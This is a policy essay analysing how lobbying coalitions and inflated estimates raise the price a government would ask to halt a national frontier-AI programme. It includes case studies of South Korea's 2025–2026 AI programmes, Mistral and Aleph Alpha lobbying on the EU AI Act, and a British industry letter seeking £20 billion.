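The entire 23 is mark-up, because an unbiased government would have asked for nothing. It exceeds the sum of 4 and 17 by 2 because the programme's true loss of 2 has to be offset only once.

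As political weight rises, the targeted benefit needed grows much less than the general transfer. If the estimates are honest and political weight, a, rises from 1.5 to 10, the general transfer needed goes from 4 to 38, while the targeted benefit, t, goes from 1.6 to about 3.5 and stays below 4 however large a becomes. A government that cares a great deal about its laboratories will therefore accept a much smaller sum if it goes to them rather than to the treasury.

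Inflated estimates are a different problem, which only better information can remove. Of the 9.2 in the last row, 7.6 is there only because the government has the wrong figures. A foreign payer can cover that amount, but it would be paying the country to give up a capability that the country was very unlikely to get.

A targeted benefit may also make the estimates less accurate. In the example, a coalition with a veto receives 4 when the government's figures are honest and 9.2 when they are inflated. Experts who expect such a benefit therefore have a reason to exaggerate, on top of any sincere optimism.

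### How large is the political weight?

The extra weight a comes from a well-known lobbying model in *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994), which aims to explain which industries a government protects from foreign competition, given that its politicians want both campaign contributions and contented voters. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) extends the model to two governments that deal with each other.

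In the model, each organised industry first promises politicians a contribution that depends on the policy they choose. The politicians then pick the policy with the best combination of contributions and public welfare. Near the chosen policy, a small policy change alters each industry's promised contribution by exactly what the change is worth to its members. The government therefore counts an organised industry's gains twice, once as part of national welfare and again through the contributions. If politicians value a dollar of national welfare w times as much as a dollar of contributions, the extra weight a is 1/w.

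Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, estimated these weights from American non-tariff import barriers in 1983. They put the weight on welfare at about 0.98 and the weight on contributions at about 0.02, so *a* is roughly 0.02.

A weight of 0.02 is far below 1.5. In the worked example, political weight raises the price only if a exceeds 0.5, because the rents must first outweigh the programme's loss. At 0.02, the rents would add only $80 million against a loss of $2 billion, and the government would still stop without payment. If its estimates were inflated, it would want about $17.1 billion as a general transfer or $16.7 billion as a targeted benefit, so targeting would save the payer very little.

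The American figure may not apply elsewhere. Goldberg and Maggi found it surprising, and they could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. A manufacturer that donates to a campaign also has less influence over a minister than a state laboratory whose director briefs him every month. But 0.02, unlike 1.5, was at least measured. If the true figure is close to 0.02, most of any mark-up must come from bad estimates, and a foreign government would do better to spend its money checking them.

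The coalition's advantage also depends on other people staying unorganised. In Grossman and Helpman's model, if every citizen belonged to a lobby, no lobby would gain at the others' expense. This fits Solingen's account of Argentina and Brazil, where nuclear establishments lost influence once people with an interest in open trade gained power.

If the government values the coalition's income so highly, though, it could close the loss-making programme and give its members the 4 directly. They would lose nothing and the country would save 2. Grossman and Helpman rule out such direct payments by assumption. They observe that governments seem to have trouble transferring income openly and use less direct means instead, which in their model are tariffs and subsidies. A national AI programme could be another such means.

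In *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021) asked Americans about buyouts, defined as schemes that fully compensate a group for a reform it would otherwise block. Majorities supported them in all three areas tested: phasing out coal power, simplifying taxes and giving amnesty to dictators in civil wars. But support was higher when the money went to individual workers than when it went to their employers. Public opinion may therefore make it easier for a government to compensate a national champion's engineers than the company itself.

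An international agreement might help, because the government could present the payment as part of a treaty and foreigners would bear the cost. But the foreign money could also make things worse. Grossman and Helpman note that politicians often regard gifts from foreign lobbies as tainted, and voters might feel the same about a laboratory that accepted American or Chinese money to stop work.

### Approval at home

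In the formula, the coalition either has a veto or does not. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes how vetoes work in practice. In Putnam's two-level game, a national leader plays at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the parties, agencies and interest groups of the leader's own country. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other.

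Any deal the leader strikes abroad needs ratification at home, a term Putnam uses broadly. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, he counts that as a failure to ratify, even though nobody has voted. A national laboratory could block an AI agreement in the same way by refusing to let inspectors into its data centre.

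Putnam calls the deals that would win approval at home the win-set. In the honest version of the worked example, a payment of 5 to the treasury is enough for a government that needs no domestic approval. If the coalition has a veto, a deal with the same payment falls outside the win-set unless the government passes at least 4 of it to the coalition.

So the value of a payment depends on how much it raises the chance of ratification, which may have little to do with its value to the country. Putnam gives the example of a trade negotiator who wants votes in a foreign legislature. A broad concession may help him less than a smaller one that wins over an undecided member. To get the Panama Canal treaty through the Senate, the Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements. In an AI coalition, payments are useful only if they go to members who would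 accept restraint if paid but not otherwise.

Outsiders have tried this too. In 1977 unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the IMF's demands for austerity in Italy. The IMF's negotiator consulted them directly and reworked the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communist party backed the new version at first, but that support collapsed when the party's moderates and hardliners quarrelled.

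Foreign offers seem to work best when a domestic group already wants the policy. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. Putnam concludes that in each country a powerful minority favoured the change but could not have won without foreign pressure. An offer to a government whose finance ministry already resents the cost of its AI programme should therefore be more likely to succeed than the same offer to a government united behind its programme.

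Ratification also matters on the paying side. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Putnam points out that doubts about ratification make the other side ask for more. If a coalition is certain to lose 4 and sees an 80 percent chance that the payer's legislature will provide the money, it needs a promise of 5.

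### When the stated price exceeds the true one

A government has no reason to reveal R. Suppose that in the honest version of the example, where R is 4, foreign governments would pay up to 20 for this country's restraint. Any payment between 4 and 20 leaves both sides better off, so the government will push for a payment near 20. To get it, the minister might blame the coalition, saying that he would gladly accept 5 himself but that his scientists and his national champion would never allow it. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

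The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that this can succeed even when everybody recognises the tactic, because a negotiator often gains power by giving up freedom. He imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. If the buyer only claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller need not believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit really is $16,000 now, and the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

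Governments can bind themselves in a similar way. Schelling describes national representatives who make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion against any concession, and union officials who persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than the full claim. A minister who tells voters that the country's survival depends on its own frontier model has done much the same. He may have meant it only as a bargaining position, but backing down would now hurt him politically, so the true reservation price has gone up. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing such ideas at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan.

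A foreign negotiator will struggle to tell a bluff from a real constraint. In 1978 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to the end to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured, and Putnam says that most American officials did not understand his domestic tactics. He also cites a study of international crises in which governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and judged them poorly when they did. Grossman and Helpman go further and assume that a government cannot see what lobbies have offered politicians in another country. Lobbies have good reason to keep their offers private, and even a public promise might not be the whole arrangement.

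Some governments can cite domestic opposition more convincingly than others. Putnam observes that a dictatorship's diplomats find it harder to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. By that reasoning, an Emirati negotiator should gain less than a French one from blaming the national champion. Humphreys refines the common belief that hardliners at home help a negotiator. He finds that negotiators gain when their own side is divided on the issues they dispute with their opponents and united on the issues where the two sides agree.

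Schelling also noticed a weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel it, warning that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the third person will get nothing. A foreign government does much the same when it offers a targeted benefit directly to the people whose objections are supposed to prevent the deal. If the buyer had made bets with many people, though, the seller might find it too expensive to reach them all. It should likewise be easier to negotiate with one national champion than with the ministries, universities and regional government behind a project like Galicia's.

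The tactic can also backfire. If the government ties itself to a price of 25 and the foreign governments will not go above 20, they reach no deal and together lose the 16 they could have shared. Inflated estimates can also prevent a deal, without any bluffing. A government that wants 23 for its treasury will get nothing from foreign governments whose limit is 20, even though it would have accepted a targeted benefit of 9.2.

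### Organising in order to be bought out

Paying coalitions may encourage more of them to form. Suppose a group of laboratories and suppliers earns rents from a programme but has never lobbied for it. If the programme ends, they lose those rents and get nothing in return. If they organise, at a cost of k, they have a chance q of receiving a targeted benefit t, so organising pays whenever q·t is greater than k. With t at $4 billion and k at $50 million, a chance of just over one in a hundred is enough, even without counting anything else they might gain by lobbying.

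Lobbying tends to cost little compared with what is at stake. Arel-Bundock and Pelc report that American tax-preparation firms spend over $30 million a year to block automatic tax returns, a reform that would save an estimated $2 billion a year.

In the worked example, this would be an expensive mistake for the payer. Before the laboratories organised, the government would have ended the programme for nothing. Once the prospect of a payment has led them to organise and gain a political weight of 1.5, the government wants 4 to end it.

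An existing coalition also has a reason to grow. If it adds staff and contracts until its rents rise from 4 to 6, with p, V and C unchanged, R rises by 3 and the minimum that a coalition with a veto will accept rises by 2. Governments that buy fishing boats to protect fish stocks run a similar risk. The buyback limits what an owner can lose on a boat, which makes boats a safer investment and can leave governments with more boats to buy.

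Arel-Bundock and Pelc describe the general problem as moral hazard, because compensating one group may embolden it, or others like it, to hold out for payment next time. With AI, those others could be in different countries. A government with no hope of reaching the frontier might start a programme in order to be paid to give it up. A payer could try to discourage this by publicly refusing early claims. Schelling notes that "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" is a very common defence in bargaining, and it would be believable from a payer facing dozens of countries with AI projects.

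Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. Arel-Bundock and Pelc measured what the public thinks of buyouts but did not test whether groups organise to get one. Grossman and Helpman discussed how their model might be extended to include the formation of lobbies in the 1992 working-paper version of *Protection For Sale*, but their 1995 model takes as given which industries are organised.

### Weak points of the formula

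Disinterested advisers can disagree about V, the value of reaching the frontier. If one puts it at 500 and another at 1,000, the price moves by 10 even when p is only 0.02, which is more than the 6 that political weight adds in the example. An outsider who calls the higher price a mark-up may just be less worried about being cut off from foreign models. Better information can improve the other estimates more, because auditors can check C and a country's past models provide some evidence about p, but no audit can show what independence is worth.

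Rents are also not always money. The director of a national laboratory may care most about leading the people who built the country's first frontier model, and money does not replace that. If he has a veto, he could refuse a sum many times his salary. Even groups that mainly want income can care how they receive it. Grossman and Helpman discuss why lobbies may prefer import protection to more efficient income transfers, and an AI firm might similarly prefer its contracts to a grant of equal value.

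Finally, the formula treats the coalition as a single actor. Suppose a server supplier receives 2 of the 4 in rents, while a laboratory and a ministry receive 1 each. Paying the supplier 4 still leaves the laboratory and the ministry with a reason to block the deal. If all three have vetoes, each can also hold out for more than it would lose, because the others get nothing until it agrees.

Yet divisions can help a foreign negotiator. Putnam gives an example in which 45 percent of voters would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Either deal can then win a majority. If 90 percent would accept only A, B has no chance. An AI coalition could be divided in this way, since a cloud company may be content to host permitted services while the ministry insists on a national model. To use such a split, though, the negotiator would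 have to know which members could block a deal, and governments tend to get that kind of judgement about foreign politics wrong.

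## One programme followed over time: South Korea, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the South Korean government set a numerical target for its sovereign AI programme. By the time it missed the target in 2026, it was already planning a second, far more expensive programme. A government that finds it is further from the frontier than it thought should lower its estimate of the chance of success (p in the formula R = pV − C + a·r), and with it the price it would ask for stopping. South Korea instead decided to spend more. Perhaps the people who gained from the first programme helped bring about the second, or perhaps events abroad convinced the government that a frontier model was worth more than it had supposed.

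### Five consortia and a target

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the national foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The ministry wanted Korean foundation models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Companies would compete for government support over several rounds until two were left.

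Five consortia won places at the start, and The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* put their combined support at 200 billion won (roughly $150 million). Their leaders were Naver Cloud (part of the internet company Naver), SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The consortia also included universities, a games developer, two Korean AI chip designers and many small software firms, so a wide range of organisations had a reason to want the project to continue. The government lent GPUs to three of the teams. The other two, Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, were also suppliers to the project, having won a separate tender to provide GPUs.

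Two of the officials in charge had worked for contestants. Bae Kyung-hoon, who became science minister in July 2025, had led LG AI Research. Ha Jung-woo, whom President Lee Jae-myung appointed as his first secretary for AI in June 2025, had run Naver Cloud's AI innovation centre. *Ha Jung-woo Enters the Race for Buk-gu Gap* (Park, 2026) describes Ha as a leading advocate of sovereign AI and a central designer of the president's plan to invest 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) in AI. Ha had proposed that the government buy GPUs in bulk, use them to develop models and give the models to start-ups for free.

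### Naver and Motif drop out

In January 2026 the ministry removed two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to remove only one. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry disqualified Naver because its model was not original enough. Naver had used open-source encoders, which convert video and audio into a form a model can process, without retraining them from scratch as the rules required. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

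The ministry then held a contest for the vacant fourth place, which Motif Technologies won. Motif was eliminated on 18 August in that month's evaluation, which allotted 40 points to benchmark tests, 35 to expert opinion and 25 to users' opinions. Motif had the best score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of AI models, but Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) suggests that it did badly with users, whose marks varied most between the teams.

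In the ministry's table, Motif was the best Korean entry, with a score of 47 on the index. The three teams that stayed in the competition scored lower. GPT 5.6 scored 61, Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus scored 63, so Motif had about three-quarters of the top score. Money Today says that meeting the target would have taken a score above 57, about 95 percent of the lowest of the three foreign scores. Measured against the highest, it would have taken 60.

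### A second programme

The ministry had been working on something bigger since April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that Korean officials saw as both a leap in ability and a threat to cybersecurity. Bae told parliament that the work began in April and talks with the budget authorities in May, according to Lee Kyung-tae's *All-Day Dispute over Frontier AI* (2026). In May and June the ministry also asked about ten experts from major AI companies whether its existing approach was good enough. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, they reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale.

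Companies in the existing project gave similar advice. The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the ministry had asked them whether to keep giving GPUs to competing firms or pool everything in one effort. They replied that competing at the frontier would require something like the new programme (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

In July Bae spoke publicly of more than 3.5 trillion won ($2.6 billion). The budget proposal the cabinet approved on 1 September contained 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), as part of an 84 percent increase in the ministry's AI spending. Seo (2026), in *3.85 Trillion Won for 10,000 Vera Rubin Chips*, lists 3.85 trillion won for Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of training data and 25 billion won for training specialists. More than four-fifths of the money would go on computing hardware,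 and much of that spending would leave the country.

Bae first planned to give this work to the two companies that won the existing competition. He told parliament on 23 October that he had changed his mind because each company had been due to receive about 1,000 GPUs, and a sudden jump to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism. The ministry decided to hold an open competition instead. During talks with the budget authorities, the funding also changed from a grant to an equity investment, so the state would own part of any company it funded. *Bae Kyung-hoon: "Not a Presidential Instruction"* (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026) covers the hearing at which Bae gave this account.

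The old project is to continue alongside the new one:

| | National foundation model project | Frontier AI programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | June 2025 | Planned for March 2027 |
| Government GPUs | About 1,000 for each finalist | 10,000 in total |
| Form of support | GPUs and data | Equity investment, with matching private money |
| Size of model, according to Bae | 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 2 trillion to about 10 trillion parameters |
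| Target | 95 percent of leading models' performance | Close to China's best open models |
| Next decision | Two finalists, February 2027 | Lead developer, from about February 2027 |

The two are more closely connected than the table suggests. Ryu said the finalists could choose to join the frontier programme, and the ministry was considering an incentive for them because they had expected continued support. An industry official quoted in Nam's article on the adrift project wanted the two linked "by any means" because companies had already committed so much to the first.

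### The vote in December

The opposition People Power Party attacked the programme throughout the autumn. Park Jeong-ha, one of its members, said that 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money would create a 16 trillion won company and hand somebody a monopoly. He claimed that the ministry had obtained its share with a three-page explanation. Bae replied that he had submitted every formal record, but that some discussions had no minutes. He would not hand over the draft budget of 29 May because the budget authorities objected, but he offered to let members read it.

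*Opposition Calls Next Year's Budget Beyond Saving* (Song, 2026) reports that on 4 November the party's members on the budget committee promised deep cuts to the frontier money, which they described as support for a particular group. Most of those cuts did not happen. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *South Korea approves record budget for 2027* (UA.News, 2026), which cites the Korea Herald for these figures. The vote covered all 825 trillion won of government spending, so it is weak evidence of members' views on the AI programme.

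The parties had argued mainly over the new Future Fund, which was for extra tax revenue from the booming semiconductor industry. The government planned to pay for the frontier investment from the fund, while the opposition wanted to repay debt with the revenue. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the opposition accepted the fund in return for tighter limits on the government's freedom to change its spending without parliamentary approval.

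The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won. Its final summary lists 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent, but the three items in the September proposal total 4.675 trillion. The ministry may have rounded down, or parliament may have made a small cut. It is hard to tell which, because the ministry published only about two pages on its final budget, according to SBS's *Science Ministry Budget Set at 29.7 Trillion Won*.

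The ministry had said it would invite applications once the budget passed. The day after the vote, people in the industry were already asking for further state support. *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* (Kim, 2026) quotes the head of an AI company who wanted the state to create early demand for AI, and a computer scientist who wanted it to be the first customer for Korean AI services. But the vice-chairman of an IT services association complained that software firms would hardly notice the budget increase. The industry is clearly divided, and firms that use or integrate models may see a frontier programme as a competitor for public money.

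### The case that the beneficiaries shaped it

The government took advice on how much to spend from people whose companies might receive the money. The advice wasn't necessarily dishonest. Engineers who have trained large models are the best judges of what a larger one needs, and they may well have been right that 1,000 GPUs would not be enough. Indian ministers had the same difficulty with Homi Bhabha, whose expert advice they relied on even though he had an interest in the spending.

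The companies had a strong reason to recommend concentration. In May and June, four teams were competing for two places with 1,000 GPUs each, so an average team could expect 500. If the same four had competed for one place with 10,000, an average team could have expected 2,500. A firm could therefore favour the larger programme even if it thought it would probably lose. It would take 20 equally strong contenders to reduce the average to 500. These figures ignore the private money that the winner must now find, but the plan may still have been a grant when the ministry consulted the companies.

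Bae's role also fits the domestic politics model, though in an unusual way. In Sagan's account, scientists propose a weapon and then look for a sponsor in the armed forces. Bae, a former laboratory head, was already a minister. He told parliament on 6 October that he had proposed the frontier programme himself, according to Seo's *Bae: "I Proposed the Frontier AI Project"* (2026). No one needed to convince him that Korea should build such a model, and he could persuade the budget authorities directly.

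His estimates also deserve some caution. Bae said that South Korea was the only country after the United States and China that could develop frontier AI, although he conceded that resources alone would not produce a model like Mythos. Ahn (2026) reports in *Ryu Je-myung: The National Model Project Will Continue* that Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American firms and aimed at China's top open models. President Lee said in his November budget speech to parliament that the money was for a model with "the highest performance in the world", in Al Bayan's wording (2026).

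Matching China's open models and having the world's best model are different goals with different odds. Suppose, for illustration, that Korea has a 30 percent chance of the first, which would be worth 20 trillion won to it, and a 2 percent chance of the second, which would be worth 500 trillion. The expected gains are 6 trillion and 10 trillion won. If ministers combine the odds of the first with the value of the second, they wrongly get 150 trillion. Anyone can download an open Chinese model cheaply, so the extra value of a Korean equivalent lies in not depending on a Chinese developer.

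### The case that they did not

The timing weakens the claim that failure enlarged the budget. Bae announced the larger sum in July, before the August evaluation confirmed that the Korean models had missed their target. The ministry was also discussing a draft with the budget authorities by 29 May, so some of the consultations, which continued into June, came after the draft. The companies may have supplied a justification for a decision that Bae had already largely made.

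Officials point to Mythos and national security, an explanation that does not depend on a coalition. Bae admitted in October that South Korea had no access to Mythos. Asked whether the ministry had designed the original project badly, Ryu replied, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" Two days earlier Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, had rejected this kind of explanation on Facebook. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already improving when the project began and that Korea had lacked a strategy. Han was not a neutral critic, having defeated Ha in a by-election in June, but he has a point, because a target set as a percentage of the leaders' performance only makes sense if its designers expect the leaders to improve.

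Naver's removal is harder to explain by political favour, because the company lost its place while its former AI chief, Ha, was the president's AI secretary. Ha left that post in April to stand for parliament, and *Korea's AI Leadership Vacuum* (Park, 2026) reports that it was still vacant in August. He returned to government on 30 August as vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, two days before the cabinet approved the budget proposal. He is therefore unlikely to have pushed the frontier programme through from the presidential office.

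A coalition can survive the loss of a member, and the remaining companies gain when a rival leaves. Companies that lost have also found other work in the programme. Kakao and KT failed to win places in 2025, but in August 2026 they and SK Telecom led the three consortia that the government chose for a public chatbot service, with a budget of 250 billion won for 2027. Bae's old laboratory has done well in the competition, but external experts and users did much of the scoring, which would have made it harder for a minister to help a former employer.

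The terms of the new programme are also less generous than its size suggests. A company keeps all of a grant, but the state receives shares in return for an equity investment, so the company earns a rent only if the state overpays. If the government paid 4.7 trillion won for shares worth 3 trillion, for example, the rent would be 1.7 trillion. The state-owned Korea Development Bank is due to review the investment, which may limit any overpayment.

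Private investors must also match the public money. If Park's figure of 11 trillion won is right, they would provide more than two-thirds of the capital, and he worried that the government would pressure companies into contributing. *Where Is the Incentive for Companies to Join?* (Yu, 2026), a reporter's column, complained in October that firms still could not tell what they would gain by taking part. This would be surprising if the firms had written the programme for themselves.

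Any mark-up in South Korea's reservation price probably comes more from optimistic estimates than from political weight. The government has been willing to drop large companies and to replace a grant with shares, which suggests that it does not place much value on any one firm's income. But it has relied heavily on the industry for estimates of what can be built and at what cost.

### Evidence that would decide

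A government's decision to go ahead with a programme shows only that R is above zero. Either a high pV or a large a·r could explain that decision, so the budget can't establish which one did.

The draft of 29 May would help, especially if it shows whether the figure of 10,000 GPUs came before or after the ministry consulted the companies. The names and employers of the ten experts would also help, along with any estimates from people who had nothing to gain. If independent specialists had arrived at a similar scale, the companies' advice would look much less suspicious.

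The competition for the money should provide more evidence about rents. If companies compete hard to invest their own capital on ordinary commercial terms, they presumably believe in the project. If they take part only when the state overpays for its shares, or when public banks supply the "private" money, the programme is closer to a subsidy. Comparisons with other countries would also help. If governments with similar security worries but no large AI companies increased their spending by as much after the Mythos announcement, South Korea's companies were probably not the main cause of its increase.

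The most direct test of whether security explains the programme would be for the United States to give South Korea a credible, long-term guarantee that it could use models as capable as Mythos. If security is the reason, the government should then want to spend less on its own model. If it kept the full 4.7 trillion won, either it did not trust the guarantee or the programme was serving some other purpose at home.

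## Lobbying records: France, Germany, Britain and the chip suppliers

South Korea's science ministry kept no minutes of some of the discussions behind its frontier budget. Lobbying in Europe is better documented, because campaigners have collected meeting registers and company papers, and firms often put their demands in open letters. This makes it easier to see who asks governments for national AI and what they would gain from it.

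### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

The best-documented case is about regulation rather than money. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed new obligations in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The final deal that Parliament and the member states reached in December, after 36 hours of talks, left out most of the binding obligations.

Much of what the public knows about the months in between comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence over EU policy. It used material from two similar groups, Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. Because all three look for undue influence, their counts of meetings deserve more trust than their conclusions about what the meetings achieved.

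Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department. The company had 22 employees. President Macron also hosted Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the state had based an announcement on something he had said the week before.

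Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O said that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's. In 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI, as did Google and Meta.

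ChatGPT came out between O's two statements, so his new job is not the only possible reason he changed his mind. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. It also says that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, but does not explain how the ban applied to them.

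Aleph Alpha, the equivalent company in Germany, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. Papers that LobbyControl obtained show the company arguing that the law should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took up the same point. In October, French, German and Italian officials met the industry to discuss cooperation, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly" rules, including for general-purpose AI.

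Both companies claimed that the Act would make a sovereign European AI industry impossible. The claim has some merit, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a firm with 22 employees than for Google. But lighter rules for small developers would have addressed that problem, while removing the obligations for nearly everyone also meant exempting the American companies that Europe wanted to regulate. The argument for regulating uses instead of models has a similar weakness. A model's dangers do depend on how people use it, but a hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model can't easily inspect it for faults.

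The politicians had their own reasons to listen. In April 2023, before any of the 12 meetings, an internal memo from the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so heavily. Aleph Alpha was therefore lobbying a ministry that already wanted something in AI to support publicly.

The final Act kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and reserved the heavier duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold in early 2024.

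In February 2024, two months after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the negotiations, asked whether the companies had been preparing the partnership while Mistral was lobbying as Europe's alternative to American firms. According to him, many people involved noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. This does not prove that the partnership talks overlapped with the lobbying, and Mistral would have wanted weaker rules with or without a partner.

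The two firms defended the policy and welcomed the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". In these remarks, neither man addressed the complaint about access.

### What Mistral asks for now

The German government had helped to weaken the law partly for the sake of Aleph Alpha, its national champion. In 2024, within a year of the deal, the company stopped competing to build large frontier models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI.

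Mistral has kept growing, and its demands have shifted from regulation to contracts. In April 2026 it published 22 proposals for the EU, which KultureGeek's *Mistral soumet 22 mesures pour accélérer l’IA en Europe* (2026) summarises. They include a preference for European suppliers when public bodies buy AI and cloud services, a tax advantage for companies that choose European AI infrastructure, a simplified residence permit for AI specialists, and a central database of out-of-copyright works.

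The preference for European suppliers could be worth the most. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on goods and services (Silva 2026, *Why “Made in Europe” Won’t Fix AI’s Deeper Problems*). If the preference moved a thousandth of that to European AI companies, they would gain €2.6 billion a year in sales. Mistral's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 was a little over $400 million, about a seventh as much.

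Macron has also helped Mistral find private customers. In June 2025 the company announced a partnership with Nvidia to build AI infrastructure in Europe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience he had advised Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, and that Macron had offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales and the state railway, SNCF, all expressed interest. 24 Chasa's *Macron Raised Up Europe's Leading Competitor to OpenAI*, a Bulgarian retelling of a September 2026 Politico report, gives this account. Mistral declined to answer questions for the Politico report, according to mitk.am's Armenian version, *How Emmanuel Macron Brought France's Favourite AI to the World Stage* (2026).

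Mistral's computing plans are much larger than they were in 2023. Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I.* (2026) lists €1.2 billion for data centres in Sweden and $830 million in loans for one near Paris with more than 13,000 Nvidia chips. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, owns shares in Mistral and is one of the lenders. In September the EU joined a €3 billion funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Public bodies that own part of the company would lose money if restraint reduced its value, so they might oppose restraint for reasons unrelated to security.

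Microsoft is still involved, on a far bigger scale. In July 2026 it agreed to help fund Mistral's European data centres and to offer its customers Mistral's models and computing. In *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, Hsiao (2026) puts Microsoft's contribution in the billions of dollars and sees the deal as a response to companies' worries about depending on American-run infrastructure. If Mistral gets the procurement preference it wants, Microsoft may therefore share the benefit.

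The next French presidential election will test how much Mistral depends on one politician, because Macron cannot stand again. If his successor cares less about the company, the political weight on its income (*a* in the price formula) will fall. France's reservation price should then fall a little too, even though the odds of reaching the frontier and the value of being there will not have changed.

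### The British letter

*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 30 September 2026) reported an open letter from British technology executives to their government. They asked for at least £20 billion of support over five years, through public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment, to be spent on computing, power, data centres and networks. They also asked for long-term contracts, a fast-track route for buying sovereign AI, financial backing for British-led models, and changes to planning and energy policy.

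Woollacott names eight signatories. Judging by their existing businesses, each has something to sell to such a programme:

| Signatory | What it could sell |
| --- | --- |
| Cosine | A British-trained AI model |
| BT | Networks and data-centre sites |
| HPE | Servers and supercomputers |
| Leonardo | Defence systems that use AI |
| Telefónica Tech | Installing and running AI systems |
| Kainos | Software for public bodies |
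| PA Consulting | Advice to government departments |
| Sopra Steria | Outsourced IT services |

Only Cosine is mainly a model developer. The others could profit from data centres and government contracts even if no British company reached the frontier. At least four of the eight have foreign parents (HPE is American, Leonardo Italian, Telefónica Tech Spanish and Sopra Steria French). They may be sincere about British independence, but they would presumably want a definition of "sovereign" that lets them bid.

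The sum requested in the letter is 40 times the £500 million budget of Britain's Sovereign AI Unit and about 18 times the government's £1.1 billion AI plan. City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’* (2026) describes the Unit as part of a £2.5 billion commitment to AI and quantum technologies, which is one eighth of the requested sum.

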